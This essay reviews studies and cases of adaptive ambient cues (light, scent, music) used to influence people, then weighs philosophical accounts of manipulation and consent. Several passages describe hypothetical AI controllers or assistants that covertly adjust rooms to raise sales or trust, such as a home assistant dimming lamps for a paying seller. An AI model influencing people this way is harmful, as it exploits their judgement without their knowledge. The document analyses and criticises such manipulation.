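*When the Environment Becomes the Interface* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether light and scent affect how people judge an AI system. In a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car, 24 people each took nine rides of about 90 seconds, one for each combination of light (blue, orange or none) and scent (mint, lavender or none), and rated every ride.

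Light and scent both affected how much people trusted the car. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a cue accounts for after setting aside the other sources, was 0.143 for light and 0.159 for scent. Trust was lowest under orange light with no scent. People also trusted the car more on rides when they found the cabin pleasant and thought the light and scent went well together.

According to the abstract, perception of the environment accounted for 66.5% of the variance in how people evaluated the journey, a much more striking figure. This links two sets of ratings that people gave after each ride: whether the atmosphere was pleasant, comfortable and appealing, and whether the travel experience was satisfying. These are nearly the same question. Someone who felt slightly sick on one ride would probably give low marks to both, whatever the lamp was doing.

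The effect of the cues themselves was much smaller. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that light and scent together accounted for about 15% of the ride-to-ride variation in a person's ratings of the journey. Even that effect may not carry over to a real car. The experimenter held the scent in a jar about four centimetres from the person's nose, so it was hardly ambient, and participants who sat through nine combinations in a row could have guessed what the experiment was about. Participants also faced no risk if they trusted the car too much.

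The result about trust is still uncomfortable, because the colour of a lamp doesn't indicate how well a car drives. One participant said that blue light felt "technological and competent". A company that controls both the driving and the cabin could raise passengers' trust by improving the driving or by changing the lamp, and changing the lamp is cheaper. Chen and colleagues set the cues in advance, so they didn't test whether a controller would learn to raise trust through lighting.

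### A home that changed its simulated occupants

A system can change people's behaviour even when its owner wants only to make them comfortable. Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, simulated a home that controlled temperature and humidity through reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The home lost a point whenever its occupant changed the settings. The occupants were also learning programs, which divided their time between rest, leisure and exercise.

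The home first learned from a standard occupant, who then needed 11 time steps to adjust the settings instead of 21. It also helped a second occupant with slightly different temperature preferences. A third occupant, whose preferences differed more, took 36 steps with the smart home and 26 without it, and began to abandon activities. When two occupants shared the home, only some pairs behaved normally.

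Suman and colleagues partly built this result in by giving the third occupant an extra reward for leaving an uncomfortable room, so it isn't surprising that the occupant left when the home got the temperature wrong. No real people took part. The simulation does illustrate a weakness of pooled data. A system that has learned from typical people may serve an unusual person badly, and that person may end up adapting to the system.

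The penalty for corrections seems a sensible but imperfect measure of comfort, because people leave the thermostat alone both when they are comfortable and when they haven't noticed a change. If a home's controller were scored on revenue from purchases and penalized for corrections, this scoring would favor changes as small as the ones Van Dyck and colleagues made to the music. The occupants could still override a change, but they would seldom know when to do so.

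### Glasses that relight a shop for one person

Rosenberg's main concern is augmented-reality glasses, which add realistic virtual objects to what the wearer sees and hears. He imagines someone in a coffeehouse whose glasses add a virtual couple at the next table talking about their new car. The system tracks the wearer's gaze, pupils and breathing. If the wearer perks up at the mention of the engine, the couple talk more about performance. This is more than an ambient cue because it is an advertisement disguised as an overheard conversation.

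Another of his examples is closer to case C. The glasses could make the aisles with more expensive products look slightly brighter to a particular shopper. Unlike the store system, they could show different lighting to two people in the same aisle.

Glasses might also remove the shortage of data, because a wearer's eyes react all the time, while a household makes only two purchases a week. At one reaction every ten seconds, it would take under nine hours to collect the 3,140 observations needed to detect an effect of d = 0.1. In practice it would take longer because reactions close together aren't independent, but it might well take weeks instead of decades.

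A system that learns to attract shoppers' attention may not increase sales. In Smith and Curnow's supermarket study, loud music changed how long shoppers stayed, with no detectable change in sales. It is also doubtful how well software can read emotions from a face.

Rosenberg proposes banning real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to optimise their persuasive effect on a person. He argues from what the technology could do, and reports no experiment in which AI-controlled glasses changed what anyone bought. His argument is strongest on the combination of private cues and constant feedback, which neither a shop loudspeaker nor a living-room lamp provides.

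### What companies use now

The best-documented large system is QSIC's audio network for the 7-Eleven chain. It was in more than 4,000 stores by April 2025, according to C-Store Dive, and 7-Eleven expected to have it in more than 12,000 by the end of July. 7-Eleven marketing executive Mario Mijares called audio the "most cost-effective way to influence consumer behaviour" in a convenience store, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *7-Eleven expands partnership with Gulp Radio* (2024).

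A sensor in each store measures the noise, and software adjusts the volume so that people can hear the music and advertisements without being overwhelmed. This is automatic control of an ambient cue, but its immediate goal is audibility. The advertisements are meant to increase sales. QSIC offers to link them to sales data, optimise them continuously, and use loyalty-card data to distinguish new shoppers from returning ones. In 2025 Mijares still described using till data to optimise advertising as a future plan. Human curators design the music playlists, which change with the time of day.

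This system is less worrying than case C because the part that optimizes for sales mostly chooses messages, which shoppers can hear and weigh. But the network could presumably put its music under the same kind of control.

C-Store Dive reports that sales of advertised products rose by an average of 5% to 9%. Convenience Store News' *7-Eleven Launches Major Expansion of Commercial Radio Network* gives the same range for a store's overall sales. That would be a far larger effect, since a store advertises only some of its products at a time, so the first version is more believable. QSIC also claims a 14% rise in categories such as snacks and cookies. All these figures come from companies with an interest in them, and none measures the benefit of adapting the advertisements separately from the benefit of advertising at all.

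Other products adjust the music itself. The Mumbai company Tringbox sells AI-driven store music that responds to the weather and the time of day, according to Retail4Growth's *Tringbox shares how intelligent, intuitive in-store music is catching on* (2026). Changing the music when it rains requires only the first two steps of the loop. Unless the system also tracks what people buy and updates its choices, it is following a rule without testing whether the rule works.

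Mood Media, which supplies music and screens to shops, goes further and says that both can adjust to "who is in the store" and how long they stay. This comes close to case C, but it is a sales description of what the technology can do, and the same page presents closer tailoring to demographics as a future development. RetailNext's *Music Matters* likewise says that the company's partner Brandtrack is still working on choosing music by shoppers' age, gender and behaviour. Digitale Medien reports that well-known fashion companies in Germany have played AI-generated music in hundreds of shops for more than a year. The companies use it to avoid licence fees, and music that adapts to the customers is the "next development step".

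*Smart and Context-Aware System employing Emotions Recognition* (Sehgal, Sharma and Anand, 2021) describes a home prototype that guesses a person's mood from their face or voice, then picks music and coloured light to improve it. Commercial products of that period left more to the user. In TNW's *Your future home wants to read your mood* (2022), people chose their own lighting scenes and scents, and automatic mood detection was still only promised. The article also quotes TNW's founder, Boris Veldhuijzen van Zanten, on the risk that a bigger company buys a trusted start-up and gets its customers' data. A new owner could also change the system's goal, so that a lamp that once dimmed to help someone relax starts dimming to help sell them something, with no new equipment.

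### Adaptive against fixed

No one appears to have published a trial in a working shop or home that compared an adaptive ambient cue with a fixed one. The claim that AI control makes music, light or scent more powerful therefore rests on calculations, studies of runners, and simulations.

A company that tested its adaptive music against silence could show a benefit that came entirely from having music. One of the pharmacy experiments had a better design. It put 60% of users in an adaptive group, sent random recommendations to 5% every Monday and sent none to the other 35%. For shop music, the fixed group should get the best single playlist the owner could have chosen, because the controller has to do better than that playlist.

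A further group would show whether responding to the shoppers makes any difference. The controller in one store would choose music to suit the people there, and a second store would play the same songs in the same order at the same times. The music would be equally varied in both stores, but only the first store's would respond to its own customers. *Optimizing beat synchronized running to music* (Buhmann, Moens and colleagues, 2018) used a similar idea, comparing music matched to runners' steps with music deliberately left unmatched. A chain with 500 stores could probably run the shop version in a few weeks.

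## Which ambient influences count as manipulation

A retailer could use a trial like that to find out whether adaptive music increases sales more than a good fixed playlist. The trial would not settle whether the music manipulates anyone, because that depends on what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that even in ordinary cases.

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Keeping them separate helps with cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), where an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This looks like both manipulation and the right thing to do. Similarly, even if the slow music in case A is manipulative, it doesn't follow that the supermarket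 should turn it off.

An ambient cue, such as a change in a shop's lighting, can be manipulative even though it alters only the room. It leaves the goods and prices as they were, so if it works at all, it works by changing the shopper. Iago, the standard example of a manipulator, also changes only Othello's surroundings when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious.

The verdicts below assume that in all four cases someone chose the cue in order to sell more.

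### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

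That last condition has an odd result for cases A and B. The French music seems the more pointed attempt to sell something, but its influence is easier to discover. A wine buyer who wonders why they suddenly want a Burgundy can notice that the music is French, while a shopper who wonders whether slow music is slowing them down has nothing to compare it with.

Slow music less clearly exploits a weakness in decision-making, since walking in time to a song isn't much of a weakness. But Susser and colleagues find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates people when it puts healthy food at eye level, because this works outside their awareness and uses a bias. If so, slow music that a manager plays for profit is probably manipulative too. They also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, which would make A a mild example.

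Cases C and D fit the definition better. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. A store system that dims the lights when it detects tired shoppers does something similar without the advertisement. Susser and colleagues also point out that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it, and people pay very little attention to a living-room lamp.

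The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he takes from Moti Gorin, a worker's rival for a promotion is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. She relapses and loses the promotion. If this is manipulation, then a shop also manipulates people when it openly dims the lights around the whisky to tempt those who are trying to stop drinking.

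Klenk also objects that if discovering an influence stops it from being manipulation, then whether a car salesman manipulates a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Governments might then conclude that they should educate customers rather than restrain salesmen.

Susser and colleagues reply that in most apparently open cases, someone has tried to hide an influence and failed. They add that once people know about the influence, they can take it into account. This reply deals well enough with the salesman, who tried to manipulate and failed, but not with the worker, who never tried to hide anything. It also assumes that people can correct for an influence they know about, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a laboratory, people discounted the influence of pleasant music, but defaults kept working after researchers disclosed them.

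### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an attempt to influence a choice is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's ability to reflect. Without the word "sufficiently," a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice would count as manipulating you. His clearest case is subliminal advertising, which would bypass reflection altogether if it worked as people imagine.

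How much reflection is sufficient depends on the choice. A loan warrants careful thought that most people don't need to give a cheap bottle of wine. Sunstein admits that some judgements, such as liking a food, are properly automatic, and that these complicate his definition. People choose many supermarket products automatically.

A shopper can still read labels, compare prices and put things back while slow music plays, so case A probably isn't manipulation on this account. Case B probably isn't either, at least for cheap wine. Case C depends on what the controller learns. If bright light makes the wine easier to find, there is little to object to, but if dim light makes tired people stop checking prices, the system is exploiting their lack of reflection. Case D depends on whether the assistant suggests a bar of chocolate or a sofa on three years' credit.

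Whether an influence is manipulative also depends on its purpose. Sunstein says that taking people to lunch to put them in a good mood isn't manipulation if you aren't trying to influence their choices. By that reasoning, a furniture shop could play music to make the afternoon pleasant without manipulating anyone, but the same music might be manipulative if the owner played it to make people overrate the sofas.

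An obvious objection is that the definition depends almost entirely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Klenk argues that it relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. Dressing up for a job interview, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difficulty. A suit worn on one day is poor evidence of what someone will be like at work, and the candidate hopes it will make a good impression anyway, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

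Sunstein thinks some vagueness is proper here, and he offers a rough sign of manipulation, which is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they learn what happened. An employer won't mind learning that a candidate dressed up for the interview, and a shopper might be mildly annoyed to learn that the music was slow on purpose. A family would probably be furious to learn that a seller paid to dim their living room lights, though perhaps more about the payment than the dimming.

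*These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a more recent piece by Sunstein, defines manipulation more narrowly, as "trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation". Slow music and accordions don't prevent anyone from deliberating. Strictly speaking, a dim lamp doesn't either, so even case D would depend on whether concealing the seller's payment counts as trickery.

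### Faulty states of mind

Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his version, these ideals are the manipulator's own. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential one but rejects it.

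One shopkeeper could therefore be manipulating customers while another who plays the same accordion tunes is not. The manipulative one thinks the French wine is overpriced and hopes that thoughts of Paris will stop customers from noticing, whereas the other thinks the wine is good and the music suits it.

In case A, walking slowly isn't a faulty belief, desire or emotion, so the manager attempts manipulation only if the aim is, for example, to make shoppers forget the time or want things the manager thinks they have no good reason to want. Case D looks worse. One typical manipulative tactic listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is creating an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. That describes the lamp well, unless the assistant is selling dim, warm lamps, because the light would then fairly demonstrate the product.

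This account has trouble explaining how pressure can be manipulative. A parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings, only a strong wish for quiet. In 2025 Noggle replied by widening the account to cover mistakes in general, including acting against one's own better judgement. The wider account would cover a recovering drinker who knows what the lights are for and believes they shouldn't buy the whisky, but buys it anyway. Critics doubt that pressure always works by causing such mistakes.

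If we judge sellers by their own standards, a seller who is sincerely deluded about the product also does not count as a manipulator. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard for that reason, but under that standard a shopkeeper who honestly misjudges a wine might count as one.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Influence can be manipulative even when such reasons exist. For example, a seller can believe that a customer would benefit from a car and still manipulate them into buying it.

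An ambient influence is manipulative if the influencer would have picked the same method even if it revealed nothing to the people it affects. In case A, slow music may give shoppers time to notice that they are out of rice, but the manager would play it just as readily if they bought things they didn't need, so the music is manipulative. The French music, the store system and the home assistant are manipulative for the same reason. Some ambient cues are not manipulative. For example, a shop might brighten the light over its wine labels because customers couldn't read them, and go back to the old lamps if the new ones didn't help.

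Klenk's account covers much of ordinary life. On a literal reading, even a café owner who plays a happy song to cheer people up is manipulating them, since the owner wants them to feel something without giving them a reason to. Klenk accepts that very many sales would count as manipulative, and replies that the word carries no blame on his account. Parents influence small children this way all the time, often rightly. That answers the objection but makes the verdict less useful, because someone who learns that case A is manipulation in this sense still doesn't know whether to object to it.

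Klenk (2024) revises this account in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replacing "careless", which suggested laziness, with "indifferent". He also allows for influences that nobody specifically intended, as long as they have a function, such as keeping people watching videos. He says that keeping the category from becoming too broad remains a key challenge.

### French music as a reason to buy French wine

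The closest philosophical debate is about nudges, which are deliberate changes to the setting of a choice that leave people free to choose otherwise. Defenders of nudges usually want to benefit the chooser, unlike the sellers in cases A to D, but the mechanisms are often similar.

In 2009 Luc Bovens argued that a general announcement isn't enough to make a nudge acceptable. A government could announce that it uses subliminal messages, and still nobody could spot one. He proposed asking whether a watchful person could, in principle, detect each instance.

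French music at a wine display passes easily. Slow music passes if the shopper knows what it is supposed to do. The light in case C probably fails, because it looks like any other light and nothing shows that it changed for the people standing under it. Case D depends on how quickly the lamp dims. Most people would notice if it dimmed by half just before a sales pitch, but not if it faded over twenty minutes.

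Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected more broadly in 2010 that influencing choices by exploiting flaws in people's judgement, rather than by rational persuasion, reduces people's control over their own deliberation even if every option stays open. This objection counts against a store system that detects when shoppers are too tired to compare prices, but less against slow music, unless walking slowly impairs judgement.

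Neil Levy replied in 2019 that many nudges do give people reasons. A default, for example, can work as a recommendation. If an employer has already ticked the box for a pension plan, that is some evidence that a well-informed person thinks the plan suits most employees, and employees can sensibly give it some weight.

Accordion music is hard to defend in the same way. In the real experiment, the researchers played French and German music on alternate days, so the music carried no information about which wines were better. An ordinary shop might play French music because it has an excellent French wine, or because it ordered too much of a bad one.

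Music can still remind people of a reason to buy something. French music might remind someone that they love Burgundy, but their reason to buy a bottle is that they love the wine, not that the music is playing. In a restaurant, the music could even help supply a reason, because it will still be playing while they drink the wine, whereas a supermarket customer will drink it at home without the music.

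The music usually isn't a reason to buy French wine, but the wines in the experiment were matched for price and dryness, and nobody needs a reason to choose between two equally good bottles. The complaint of manipulation is more serious if the shop uses the music to sell a worse or more expensive wine.

### No neutral room

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, argue that whoever designs the setting of a choice inevitably influences it, and so might as well do it for people's good. This seems even more obvious for rooms, since even a silent room affects the people in it.

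The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival on purpose. Likewise, a shop's need for some light doesn't excuse light that the owner chose to make people careless.

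The story shows that inevitability is a bad excuse, but it doesn't show that every deliberate choice needs an excuse. Jones harms his rival, while a manager who picks slow music may harm nobody. Sunstein makes a similar distinction about describing risks. Any description needs some framing, but someone who says a risk will "triple" when it would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000 is choosing to frighten people.

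The excuse is also weaker for case C than for case A. A supermarket must have some sound level, even if that is silence. But it can easily avoid lights that respond to whoever is standing under them, because the shop would still be lit if the owner switched off the controller.

Lighting may never be neutral, but it is useful to compare it with the lighting the owner would choose if it had no effect on sales. That choice would probably depend on comfort, safety and the electricity bill. The more the actual lighting differs from it, and the more that difference is meant to change what people buy, the more the owner needs to justify it.

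### Hijacking and entrapment

In *Pulling Our Strings*, the philosopher Tom Poljanšek (2026) argues that AI's deepest power to manipulate lies in what people bring to an experience before they reflect on it. He calls this the "background", meaning the habits and associations, partly learned from a culture, that give a place or an object its atmosphere. Someone who has seen enough advertisements with palm trees, for example, associates a beach with cocktails and holidays without thinking about it.

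He distinguishes two ways to exploit this. Background hijacking uses associations people already have. Background entrapment changes those associations over time, so that the same things come to feel different. He compares AI systems to a DJ who reads a crowd, picks the next record to suit it, and over the years also teaches the crowd to enjoy new music. He thinks AI applications do both without people noticing or consenting, whereas dancers have chosen to listen to the DJ.

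Case B is a good example of hijacking that required only a tape player. Entrapment is the more original idea. For example, if a home assistant dimmed the lights before every suggestion for a year, dim light alone might eventually put people in the mood to buy something. There is some precedent for businesses teaching people such associations, since fast-food chains may be why red walls encourage indulgence.

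Poljanšek's evidence is mostly about social media, and little of it tests entrapment. He cites a 2014 experiment in which Facebook changed the emotional content of the posts that about 689,000 people saw. This changed the words they used in their own posts, but the largest effect was very small (d = 0.02), and the experiment lasted a week. It is poor support for his suggestion that continuous exposure could make a cheerful person darker and more aggressive.

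He also quotes the former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams, who says the company tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies so it could show them beauty advertisements. An earlier leak concerned Facebook's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure, and Susser and colleagues report that the company denied using that information to target advertisements. If Wynn-Williams is right, this is an ugly case of hijacking, but it doesn't show that anyone's background changed.

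He also gives the example of a film company, founded by people close to the data firm Palantir, that wants to make audiences feel proud to be American. Film-makers had this aim long before AI. More relevantly, he cites research suggesting that some platforms now optimise for long-term measures such as whether users keep coming back. That would give a company a motive to change its users' habits, but it does not show that the company can change how a room feels to them.

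None of this evidence concerns light, scent or music in a physical room. A direct test would need two groups of households to use the same assistant for several months. In one group the lights would dim before each suggestion, and in the other they would dim equally often at random times. The researchers would then dim the lights in both groups without suggesting anything and see whether people in the first group bought more.

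Even a positive result wouldn't make all entrapment manipulative, since schools, friends and good DJs change people's associations too. Poljanšek objects to AI systems because people don't notice the influence or agree to it, so his view still depends on something like the hidden-influence account.

### Small effects

Calling ambient cues manipulation may seem excessive if their effects are small. Sunstein has some sympathy with this view, since he thinks manipulation is everywhere, often does little harm, and can even be fun. He thinks the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing deliberation, so it is weaker for a cue that barely works.

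A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, such as the one shopper in 100 who buys a bottle of whisky because of an ambient cue. In a supermarket with 2,400 customers a day, that would be 24 people. The small average doesn't weaken any of their complaints, although neither they nor the store could tell which shoppers the cue had affected.

Susser and colleagues go further and say that manipulation always does some harm, because it damages the process of deciding even when the result is good. If someone secretly steered you into giving up a bad habit, you might be pleased to have quit and still disturbed that you couldn't explain your behaviour. Klenk and Hancock object in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that manipulation doesn't by definition reduce autonomy, and that any claimed loss of autonomy needs evidence. Any loss of autonomy over a single bottle of wine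 must be tiny.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. This would explain why case D seems worse than case B even if the lamp has less effect than the accordion music. It is hard to name a right that French music in a supermarket infringes, but people have a much better claim to decide who controls the lights in their own home.

If the cue has no effect, nobody has been manipulated, but someone may still have tried. A manager who plays slow music to make shoppers careless has tried to take advantage of them, even if they buy exactly what was on their lists.

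### Whose aims count

A bandit algorithm that dims the lights on Friday evenings to sell whisky would have no information that its buyers were trying to stop drinking, and the owner might not know either. It would be strange if this meant the system wasn't manipulating them, when a shop assistant who tempted the same people on purpose clearly would be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to approach whether a system without intentions can manipulate. One could say that manipulation never requires intention, but then it is hard to explain why cold weather isn't manipulative. Sunstein insists on an intentional manipulator partly for this reason. One could say instead that a system without intentions can't manipulate, but that would give companies a strong incentive not to find out how their software works. Some philosophers use the word in a looser sense for machines.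 Others follow Klenk and look for a lack of concern, in the system or its designers, about how the influence works.

In practice, the owner's aims are the place to start. In case C, the owner told the system to raise spending, gave it control of the lights and scent, and didn't rule out any way of using them. Marcia Baron has argued that someone can manipulate by combining intent with recklessness, wanting a result and not caring enough how they get it. The owner in case C is in much the same position as one who pays a salesman on commission and asks not to hear the details.

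The owner may also learn of an effect later. If the supplier sends a report showing that Friday's dim light leads the same few customers to buy whisky every week, and the owner leaves the system running, those sales are no longer an unforeseen side effect.

Case D has at least three parties. The seller wants a sale but may not know that the assistant controls the lamps. The family bought the assistant to serve their own aims. The company that runs the assistant knows about both the payment and the lamps, and it decided that a sale was a good enough reason to change the lighting. The company therefore bears most of the responsibility, though a seller who asked for the lighting shares it.

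### The verdicts

| Account | A: slow music | B: French music | C: store system | D: home assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Mildly, if slowing people down exploits a weakness | Borderline, since the cause is easy to find | Yes, if it exploits weaknesses that shoppers can't easily discover | Yes, if the family can't easily discover it |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2015) | Probably not | Probably not for cheap wine | Yes, if the cue works by making people less careful | Probably, and more so for a large purchase |
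| Faulty states of mind (Noggle, 1996) | Not usually | Only if the seller thinks the music misleads | Unclear if the owner has no idea how the cue works | Yes, if the seller or the company thinks the mood flatters the product |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The purpose of the cue changes the verdict more often than any other feature. If the manager in case A plays slow songs only because the staff like them, the music isn't manipulation on any of the four accounts.

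It also matters whether the cue helps people see reasons that bear on their choice. Better light over a wine label is acceptable on every account of manipulation, while light that makes the label harder to read is suspect on all of them if the owner chose it for that purpose. Whether people can discover the influence is decisive for Susser and colleagues, less important for Sunstein and Noggle, and irrelevant for Klenk.

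None of the four definitions mentions adaptation or AI. A fixed playlist might be manipulative, and a controller that dims a bedroom because its owner wants to sleep isn't manipulating anyone. Adaptation indirectly affects whether an influence counts as manipulation, because an adaptive system can find weaknesses that no manager would have thought to look for and make the influence harder to trace. It also lets the system's owner profit from a method that nobody consciously chose.

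## What disclosure and consent should require

If the owner of the store system in case C told shoppers what the lights were for and they agreed, most of the objections would be much weaker, because the influence would no longer be hidden and anyone who disliked it could refuse. But it is hard to get consent from everyone in a room, and people disagree about whether a shop needs consent at all.

### One setting for everyone

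Consent normally covers one person and one act, as when a patient refuses an operation without cancelling anyone else's. But a store can't brighten the lights for one shopper who objects to dim light without brightening them for everyone else in the aisle.

Requiring everyone to agree would usually block the system. Suppose each shopper has a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 people in an aisle agree is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and for 100 people it is less than 1%. A majority vote would succeed more often, but shoppers who voted against the lighting would still be exposed to it.

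Some of the people in a room never accepted any terms. In case D, one adult presumably agreed to something when they set up the home assistant. Their children and the friend who came to dinner didn't, but the lamp dims for them too.

Businesses often treat presence as consent. Kayanadath (2021), in *Dark Potentials in Smart Environments*, gives the example of a car park that photographs number plates and has a sign outside saying so, and anyone who drives in is taken to have agreed. Kayanadath worries that customers will have little choice once most businesses have such systems. A shopper can avoid one supermarket that adjusts its lights to the crowd, but if every supermarket in town does it, going in to buy food is no longer evidence of consent.

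### Four ways to tell people or ask them

An owner can do at least four different things, and people often call all of them "consent":

- Notice at the door: a sign tells people about the system before they enter.
- Notice of a change: people get a signal when the system alters the room.
- Prior opt-in: the system stays off until the people it affects have agreed.
- Override: people can stop or reverse a change after it has happened.

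A notice at the door is cheap, and it is enough for someone who can easily go elsewhere. It is also the best way to warn people with asthma or migraines about a scent. The warning matters most in vehicles, since a passenger can't get off a moving train. The scented tram in Montpellier suggests that an announcement doesn't have to ruin a harmless cue.

Telling people in a room about a change helps with a different problem, which is that they usually have nothing to compare the new conditions with. The owner can do this without interrupting anyone. For example, a small blue lamp above the aisle could come on whenever the controller is adjusting the light, like the red light on a camera that is recording.

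Opt-in consent works best in a home or a private car. In a shop, it can cover the use of a person's data but not the lighting, because other customers share it. A member of a loyalty scheme might let the system use their past purchases, but the lighting it chooses also falls on the stranger next to them.

People can use an override without understanding the system, but they have to notice that something has changed, and in a shop the staff would have to operate the override. A shop could more simply switch its adaptive controller off at fixed hours, so that people could avoid it without having to persuade the staff. The British supermarket Morrisons introduced a similar timetable in 2018, with a weekly "Quieter Hour" of dimmer lights and no music, mainly for autistic customers.

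### Locked thermostats in Colorado

Some electricity companies pay customers for permission to adjust their thermostats when demand is high, which is about as close as an ambient cue has come to proper opt-in. Customers in Xcel Energy's Colorado programme received a $100 credit and then $25 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). They could normally override the company's setting, but not during an "energy emergency".

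On 30 August 2022, during hot weather and a power plant outage, Xcel declared its first energy emergency in Colorado and locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes one customer whose thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C) at home.

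Xcel replied, correctly, that the programme was voluntary. The company also had a serious reason for the lock. If too many people turn their air conditioning back up during a shortage, the power may fail for everyone.

The customers' complaint was reasonable too. The man with the stuck thermostat said he could normally override messages like this one. He had learned from experience that he was in control, and people learn more from experience than from a clause in the terms and conditions. KNSI's *22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) reports that some customers felt "dumb" for signing up.

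A company that plans to remove an override should remind people shortly beforehand, and not rely on what they signed years ago. It should also let anyone whose health is at risk from the heat opt out, since the person in danger may be a baby or an elderly parent and not the person who signed up.

Override logs are better evidence of what customers accept here than they would be in case D, because customers are much more likely to notice a hot bedroom than a slowly dimming lamp.

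Few people opted in to the programme, even for money. KNSI reports that about 45,600 customers enrolled, which would be 3.5% of Xcel's 1.3 million customers in Colorado. The 22,000 who lost control of their thermostats would be 1.7%. Many of the customers who didn't enrol had no smart thermostat, so not all of them refused.

### Stratumseind

Stratumseind is a nightlife street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven with about 50 bars and other businesses. From 2014 to 2018, researchers from the local university and the technology company Philips tested whether street lighting could reduce aggression there, and nobody on the street opted in. The researchers reasoned that darkness makes people feel anonymous, whereas bright light makes them more self-aware and so better behaved.

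Maša Galič describes the project in a chapter of *The Boundaries of Data*, edited by van der Sloot and van Schendel (2024). Sensors counted visitors, tracked how they walked and measured noise. The project also collected figures on the weather, beer sales, rubbish and the mood of tweets about the street. Vlassenrood (2018), in *Embassy of Data*, adds that equipment at one end of the street measured stress in people's voices, and that the project recorded full moons and final exams in a calendar.

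The project manager, Tinus Kanters, later said the lights had not influenced the atmosphere as hoped and any effect was "hardly measurable". Eindhoven News' *Anti-aggression lighting tested on Stratumseind* also reported plans to use smell, but no results for smell seem to have appeared.

According to Vlassenrood, until at least late 2017 there were no signs telling visitors that they were walking into a laboratory. Rathenau Institute's *Are smart-city practices putting pressure on public values?* mentions a few signs that showed the presence of a camera but didn't explain how the data was used. Visitors could not have learned about the experiment with the lights from any sign on the street.

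The purpose would have been worth explaining too. The wider project was meant to reduce vandalism and policing costs, but Galič also lists the goals of attracting more visitors, keeping them there longer and getting them to spend more. A sign that mentioned only safety would have left out these other goals, which are the part of the project most like case C.

There is still a good case for the lighting. Schuilenburg and Peeters (2018), in *Smart cities and the architecture of security*, contrast it with hostile design, such as spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping in a doorway. Galič imagines a couple, Bart and Marloes, who are shouting and breaking glasses outside a bar. They calm down when the system brightens the lights instead of alerting the police, and most people would prefer that to a night in a cell.

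Galič and Raphaël Gellert call this "atmospheric profiling". The system profiles the mood of the street, not Bart or men like him, and then alters the street to affect the people in it. It is doubtful whether data protection law covers this, because the system never needs to identify anyone.

Their argument also shows why the usual request for consent, which is about data, is inadequate here. Bart could refuse to let the city store his blurred image, and the lights would still affect him. They would also affect people nearby who weren't arguing with anyone, as Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, points out. Any agreement would have to cover the influence as well as the data.

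Galič suggests that such lighting may fail partly because it is the same for everyone, so it can't exploit any one person's weaknesses. That may be right, or brighter street lamps may just have little effect on drunk people. Either way, the researchers couldn't have known beforehand that the lights would fail, so the result doesn't excuse the missing signs.

No one can get opt-in consent from every visitor to a busy street. But a street, unlike a supermarket, has an elected council that can debate an experiment in public and answer for it afterwards. With that oversight and a clear sign at each end of the street, the experiment would have been fairly easy to defend.

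### A standard for signs

Cities have begun to test a common design for such signs, called Digital Trust for Places and Routines. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, started it in 2019 while planning a high-tech district in Toronto that it later abandoned. The start-up Helpful Places now runs it. *Cities pilot icons to raise awareness of sensors* (Wray, 2022) lists pilots in Boston, Washington, the Canadian town of Innisfil and the Angers region of France.

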